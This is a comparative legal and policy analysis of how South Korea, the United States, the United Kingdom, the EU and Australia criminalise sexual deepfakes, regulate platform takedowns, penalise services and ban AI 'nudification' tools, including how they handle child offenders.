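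The authorities have used blocking instead. On 24 August 2026, KCSC's successor announced that it had asked for blocks on 64 sites that generate pornography or deepfakes with AI, according to 이데일리's *실제 인물 사진으로 성적 딥페이크까지…AI 음란물 생성 사이트 64건 차단* (2026). All were overseas, according to OECD's *South Korea Blocks 64 AI Deepfake Porn Sites for Rights Violations* (2026). Blocking may deter curious teenagers who do not know how to get around it, which has some value because so many suspects are teenagers. But it does not close the sites, punish their operators or affect programs already installed.

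### Did Korea punish users first?

| In force | New rule | Who must obey it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | no making of fakes for distribution, no distributing | users |
| December 2020 | delete known fakes | online services |
| October 2024 | no making in private, possessing or viewing | users |
| January 2026 | label AI output | companies offering generative AI |
| August 2026 | blocks on 64 sites | Korean internet providers |

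In May 2020, the National Assembly imposed duties on platforms that carry deepfake sexual images, two months after it passed the first deepfake offence and more than four years before it made viewing such images a crime. The claim that Korea punished users before it regulated suppliers is therefore only partly right, because it is wrong about platforms.

South Korea began penalizing users of deepfake tools more than five and a half years before it placed any general duty on generative AI companies, and that duty only concerns disclosure. Legislators had some reason to begin with users in 2020, when many fakes were made with ordinary editing software that few people would want to ban. They had less reason to leave the tools unregulated in 2024, when police were already examining programs built to make sexual deepfakes.

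A ban on those tools might have prevented fewer crimes than its supporters expect. 백 and 박 report that in the court judgments Cho Hye-min studied, offenders had used a phone app in 13.8 percent of cases, Photoshop in 8.8 percent and a Telegram bot in 1.3 percent. Many others had ordered the fake from somebody else. Cho Hye-min concluded that regulating the technology could not prevent the crime by itself. But most of the judgments concern crimes committed before the tools became so easy to use, and the people who took those orders also needed software. Cho Seung-no, the Seoul cybercrime team leader, told the 2026 forum that offenders could now make a video to their own specifications with a few prompts.

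As the tools become easier to use, these crimes require less skill or planning and depend more on whether a service accepts the request. A rule requiring companies to refuse to sexualise photographs of real people would act before there was a victim, unlike deletion requests and prosecutions. Foreign operators could ignore the rule, as they ignore correction requests, but this would be harder for app stores, payment companies and large AI firms with Korean customers. The government already proposes to cut off the advertising and bank accounts of sites that distribute the images.

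## What other countries chose, compared with Korea

The United Kingdom and the European Union have banned tools that undress people in photographs, but Korea has not. Korea punishes people just for watching a fake of an adult, while English law, EU law and federal law in the United States and Australia do not. The table shows the law on fakes of adults as of early December 2026. The American and Australian columns leave out state law.

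| | Korea | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a fake and keeping it | crime, up to 7 years | no crime | crime in England and Wales since February 2026 | left to member states | no crime |
| Sharing a fake | crime, up to 7 years | crime, up to 2 years | crime | member states must make it a crime by June 2027 | crime, up to 6 years |
| Possessing or viewing | crime, up to 3 years | no crime | no general offence | left to member states | no crime |
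| Time to remove | as soon as the service knows | 48 hours after a valid request | 48 hours after a report (start date unclear) | promptly, with no fixed number of hours | 24 hours after a regulator's notice |
| Penalty for a service that fails to remove | up to 3% of sales | $53,088 per violation | up to 10% of worldwide revenue | up to 6% of worldwide turnover | civil penalty |
| Undressing tools | no ban, some sites blocked | no ban | crime to make or supply since June 2026 | banned since 2 December 2026 | safety codes, ban announced |
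| Minimum age for a criminal conviction | 14 | varies by state | 10, or 12 in Scotland | varies by member state | 10 in federal law, higher in some states |

### Making, keeping and watching

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, prohibits "knowingly publishing" real or synthetic intimate images without consent, as Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explain in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. Making fakes of an adult and keeping them is not a federal crime, and it was not a crime in Korea either until October 2024. Some states go further. 백 and 박 note that Texas made producing a fake of an adult a misdemeanour in 2023, punishable by up to a year in jail, and that more than 20 states treat possession of fakes of children as a serious crime.

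The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women sets minimum rules that member states must write into national law by 14 June 2027. It requires them to punish making a sexual deepfake only if the maker then makes it accessible to the public and the conduct is likely to cause serious harm. This is narrower than Korea's first law, passed in 2020, which covered making a fake to send to one friend. Member states can go beyond the directive, so protection will still vary between them.

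English law is the closest to Korea's. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share, or threaten to share, intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of creating such a deepfake of an adult and of asking someone to create one. These took effect on 6 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. As in Korea since 2024, prosecutors do not have to prove that the maker intended to share the deepfake.

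Korea has no equivalent of the English offence of requesting a fake. Such an offence would be useful there because many Korean offenders order their fakes from somebody else. Korean prosecutors can charge these clients with inducing the crime, but the English offence applies even if nobody makes the picture. English law also lists the body parts and acts that make an image intimate, and it includes images of people covered only by underwear. This makes it more predictable than Korea's test of "sexual desire or shame", but it would probably not cover the tight clothing that a Seoul judge thought could meet the Korean test.

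Korea's experience supports England's decision to punish people who make sexual deepfakes even if they don't intend to distribute them, because Korea's 2020 law did not cover men who kept their fakes to themselves. The case for copying Korea's viewing offence is weaker, because no published figure shows that anyone has been tried only for viewing.

A viewing offence would also be harder to enforce where pornography is legal. Korean law bans the distribution of obscene material whether or not the people in it consented, so a Korean viewer has less reason to assume that a video is lawful. A viewer in London or Los Angeles can more plausibly claim to have mistaken a fake for a professional production. The United States also has a constitutional obstacle, because its Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that the state may not punish people for possessing obscene material at home. England has fewer objections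 in principle, and in October 2026 the Ministry of Justice published guidance, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, on new offences that cover possession of some kinds of pornography.

There is little evidence so far on whether the English creation offence is working. In January 2026 Greater Manchester Police (2026) answered a freedom of information request about deepfake cases since June 2025. Staff had searched crimes recorded under the older sharing offences for words such as "deepfakes" and "AI", and found two. Cleveland Police (2026) replied that they held no information because deepfakes had no crime type of their own until 6 February, and warned against comparing their answer with any other force's.

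The Manchester figure can't be compared directly with Korea's. Korean police counted 1,553 deepfake offences in the year to October 2025, excluding the fakes of minors that they classed as exploitation material. At that rate, a force serving nearly three million people would have had about 50 in those seven months. But the creation offence was not yet in force in England, and the Manchester search found only cases where an officer had typed one of the chosen words. Korea's figure came from a national crackdown under a law that already covered makers and viewers. The British figures will be more useful once forces have a full year under the new crime type, although Korea's experience in 2024 suggests that they will then reflect publicity as much as offending.

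Punishing makers also depends on finding them. Korea's clearance rate rose after 2023 largely because Telegram had begun to supply phone numbers and IP addresses. Korean phone companies check their subscribers' identities, so a Korean number usually leads to a name. Australia and many EU countries have similar rules. In Britain and the United States, people can buy prepaid SIM cards without showing identification, so a phone number from Telegram may not identify the user. The IP address may help, but account data alone is unlikely to bring the same improvement there as in Korea.

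### Who must remove an image, and how quickly

American platforms have had to remove intimate images on request since 19 May 2026. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the duty covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' content. Platforms have 48 hours after receiving a valid request to remove the image and its duplicates. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. It also takes complaints about platforms that have no process for requests (FTC, 2026). Its business guidance, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), suggests giving each request a tracking number so that victims can follow its progress.

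The British rule is similar. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, platforms must have systems that take an image down as soon as reasonably practical and within 48 hours of a report. Ministers must also designate a registry for such images, so that victims do not have to report every copy themselves. Courts must give reasons if they decline to order an offender to delete the images. It is unclear whether the 48-hour duty had taken effect by early December 2026. In September Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator, warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

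Australia gives the power to order removal to a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. According to 백 and 박, its staff first ask a service informally to take the content down. If the service refuses and the content is clearly illegal, the commissioner can send a notice requiring removal within 24 hours to the service and to the person who posted it. Korea's commission also begins with a voluntary request, but it can't punish anyone who ignores a formal request.

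The EU's Digital Services Act requires every hosting service to provide a way to report illegal content and to act on reports promptly, but it sets no deadline in hours. Platforms must also give priority to reports from organisations known as "trusted flaggers". 백 and 박 point out that these duties do not cover private chats on Telegram and WhatsApp, which count as personal communication rather than hosting. Korea's regulator also gave an assurance in 2020 that private conversations would not be covered, and the trade in fakes of classmates and colleagues continued in private rooms.

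A 48-hour removal deadline is most useful against companies that intend to comply, since it may get them to delete images faster. Korea's removal data suggest that such companies host few of the images. Few of the fakes that the Korean commission reviews are on X or Telegram, and most are on foreign sites that rarely respond to its requests. A deadline puts much less pressure on sites that make money from such videos and whose owners are hard to identify.

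Even so, the American law could do more for Korean victims than most of Korea's own rules. Most of the sites the Korean support centre deals with use American servers. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not limit requests to Americans, and an authorised representative can make a request for a victim, so the centre's staff could presumably file them. The Korean government also plans to send complaints to the FTC. However, the duty to remove images falls on whoever runs the service, not on the company that rents out the server, and many of those operators may live outside the United States.

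Another advantage of the direct duty is that no official has to approve a request before the platform must act. Under the American law, the 48 hours begin when the platform receives the request. In Korea, thousands of sexual images waited for removal when the commission stopped reviewing content for several months. Monash Lens reports that Seoul's city government responded with an AI system that looks for illegal images around the clock, but searching for images does not block the sites that refuse to delete them. The drawback of the American approach is that platforms will sometimes delete lawful pictures, because they have only two days to decide and can be fined for leaving an illegal image up but not for removing a lawful one.

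Other countries would have trouble copying Korea's fallback of blocking websites. Because distributing pornography is illegal in Korea, officials can ask internet providers to block a whole site without showing that any woman in its videos objected. Where pornography is legal, a regulator needs evidence about consent, which usually means a complaint from the person shown. An American agency would also face a serious free speech challenge if it ordered providers to block a site that carried some lawful material. Being unable to block sites may matter less than it seems, since Korea's blocks miss more than half of the illegal sites still running.

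### Fines for services and for individuals

The maximum fines abroad are mostly larger than Korea's. Britain can fine a platform up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or block it, according to the law firm JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*. The American penalty is $53,088 per violation, so the total could grow quickly for a company that ignores thousands of requests. Korea's maximum of 3 percent of sales applies only if a company deliberately fails to delete the images.

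Korea's dealings with Telegram are a reason to doubt that the size of the maximum fine matters much by itself. Telegram began to share user data after French authorities arrested its founder, without any known Korean fine. Few governments will get the chance to make such an arrest. A fine can have the same effect only if the regulator can reach the company's offices, customers or bank accounts. Regulators almost everywhere can do this with Meta and Google, but almost none can with small pornography sites.

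Australia has the clearest case of a regulator using civil penalties against a person who posted deepfakes. eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* reports that in September 2025 the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500. He admitted posting the deepfakes on a website that has since closed. In *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)* (Longbottom, 2025), the court had to decide whether to treat his posts as one course of conduct or as separate breaches, which affects how high a penalty can go.

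The penalty, more than US$200,000, is over six times the largest fine that a Korean court can impose for making or distributing a fake. But a Korean court could have sent him to prison, which isn't possible under a civil penalty. The legal scholar Clare McGlynn, who gave expert evidence in the case, writes in *Prof McGlynn's Expert Testimony Key to Landmark Deepfake Abuse Case in Australia* (McGlynn, 2025) that the judge relied on her evidence in finding that civil penalties can deter other people. That is a reasonable assumption for a court to make, but one case can't show that it is true. Even after apprehending well over a thousand people in a year, Korea hasn't established that its law deters people.

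This case also cannot be compared with Korean arrests. Rotondo was an adult who posted pictures of well-known women on a public site and at first refused to comply with removal notices, so the regulator knew whom to sue. Most Korean suspects are teenagers or young adults, many with little money, and police often have to identify them first. A civil penalty of that size would be pointless against a schoolboy, but it might suit an adult who repeatedly posts fakes and ignores removal orders, since a regulator can act without waiting for prosecutors.

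Suing a large company also takes time. In May 2026 the same court granted orders against X for failing to report to eSafety in the required manner and form, in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (Wheelahan, 2026). The case had been before the court since 2023, even though X admitted the breach. It concerned a duty to provide information, not deepfakes, but a dispute over deletion in Korea would probably take at least as long.

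### The tools

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer a "generator of purported intimate images". The offence took effect on 29 June 2026 and carries up to three years in prison. The generator can be a program, a file or an online service. It counts only if a reasonable person would consider that the defendant was supplying it for making such images, so an ordinary photo editor should fall outside the offence even though people can misuse it. A defendant who proves that he took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual images has a defence. Company directors who agree to the offence, or knowingly allow it, are liable along with the company.

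The government brought in the offence after Baroness Bertin, a member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment (Hanson and Levitt, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, 2026). The Home Office did not publish its guidance for police on how to use the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), until 15 October. No figures on arrests appear to exist yet. Another section of the same Act makes it a crime to possess, as well as to make or supply, a tool made for generating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, but the section had not taken effect by August 2026.

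The EU regulates the product instead of creating a crime. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems for generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Providers can't sell a system in the EU without adequate safeguards against such output, such as refusing certain prompts or detecting abuse. National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules, enforce the ban with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of annual turnover, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). The ban covers both selling and using such systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

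The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act did not include this ban; the member states and the European Parliament added it during the negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. 백 and 박 had read the original Act as already banning some of these tools, reasoning that they use manipulative techniques likely to cause serious harm. An express ban is safer, because a company that digitally undresses women at a customer's request is not obviously manipulating the customer.

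The two approaches would treat a general chatbot differently. If the British offence had been in force when users had Grok put women into bikinis, a court would have had to decide whether a reasonable person would regard xAI as supplying a tool for intimate images. Under the EU rule, the question is whether the company had adequate safeguards. The EU rule covers only "realistic" material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It may therefore not cover some bikini pictures, or the crude edits that made up most of the Korean cases in Han Min-kyung's study.

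The UK government said its criticism had led to the removal of the Grok function, but several other governments, including Korea's, were also pressing the company, and the change was incomplete.

Federal law in the United States does not ban the tools, so the FTC has used the removal duty against companies that offer them. It sent warning letters to 12 that appeared to give victims no way to request removal of images from their platforms. A company could respond by adding a request form and keep selling the service. The letters are an early sign that the agency is using the Act. They are meant to change companies' conduct, so they are not comparable with Korea's blocks on 64 sites, which are meant only to keep Korean users away.

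Australia has used industry rules while it prepares a ban. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a company in Britain that ran two of the world's most visited sites for making sexual deepfakes, which people had used to create sexual images of Australian schoolchildren. The services have since relaunched under a new owner with more safeguards, including age checks. In May 2026 eSafety (2026) directed another service to comply with industry codes that took effect that March. The government announced the ban in September 2025, but eSafety was still waiting for it in May 2026.

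The British company is an example of how a law in one country can help people in another. Australia could warn the company and Korea could have blocked its sites, but since June 2026 British police have been able to prosecute suppliers based in Britain. The offence also covers acts abroad by British citizens and companies. If the countries where operators live pass similar laws, Korea may benefit more from them than from blocking sites itself.

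It is uncertain how much a ban would have prevented in Korea. Few of the offenders in Cho Hye-min's judgments had used a phone app or a Telegram bot, though most of those cases predate today's tools. Others had used Photoshop, which neither the British nor the European rule aims to stop. A ban could probably prevent a larger share now, because so many Korean suspects are teenagers and a service that refuses a prompt can stop a curious 14-year-old before there is a victim. The British and EU rules are too recent to provide any evidence.

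### Offenders who are children

The creation offence in England and Wales covers only fakes of adults. A boy who makes one of a classmate under 18 falls under the Protection of Children Act 1978, which sets a maximum sentence of ten years and no minimum. That Act treats a composite as showing a child if it gives that predominant impression, even if some of the physical characteristics are an adult's. The Korean Supreme Court's August 2025 ruling on composites left nearly the same point unclear.

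Korean prosecutors must choose between an exploitation-material charge, which carries at least five years in prison, and an article that allows a fine. American federal law has an offence in between. Producing sexual material with a real child carries at least 15 years there, but distributing an altered picture of an identifiable minor, or making one in order to distribute it, carries at most 15. A similar offence in Korea would let prosecutors charge an adult who makes fakes of schoolgirls without having to prove that the whole image is clearly recognisable as a child, and it would let judges be lenient with a 16-year-old offender.

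A 12-year-old who makes a sexual deepfake can't be convicted of a crime in Korea but can be in England, where criminal responsibility begins at ten. The difference may be small in practice, because since 2016 police in England and Wales have been able to record a child's offence involving sexual images without taking formal action, if such action would not be in the public interest. Korean police have to refer such cases to the juvenile court or a prosecutor.

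Korea had 895 teenage suspects in a single year, so it has far more experience of this choice than any English force appears to have, judging by the British disclosures. But it has not published what happened to those suspects, so foreign governments can't yet learn from Korea which response works best. They should also be careful when comparing the proportion of suspects who are teenagers. Korean pupils can report fakes through their schools, which makes young offenders easier to find, and the 2024 scandal was about schools. A country where victims report mainly to platforms may see a larger share of adults, even if its teenagers behave the same way.
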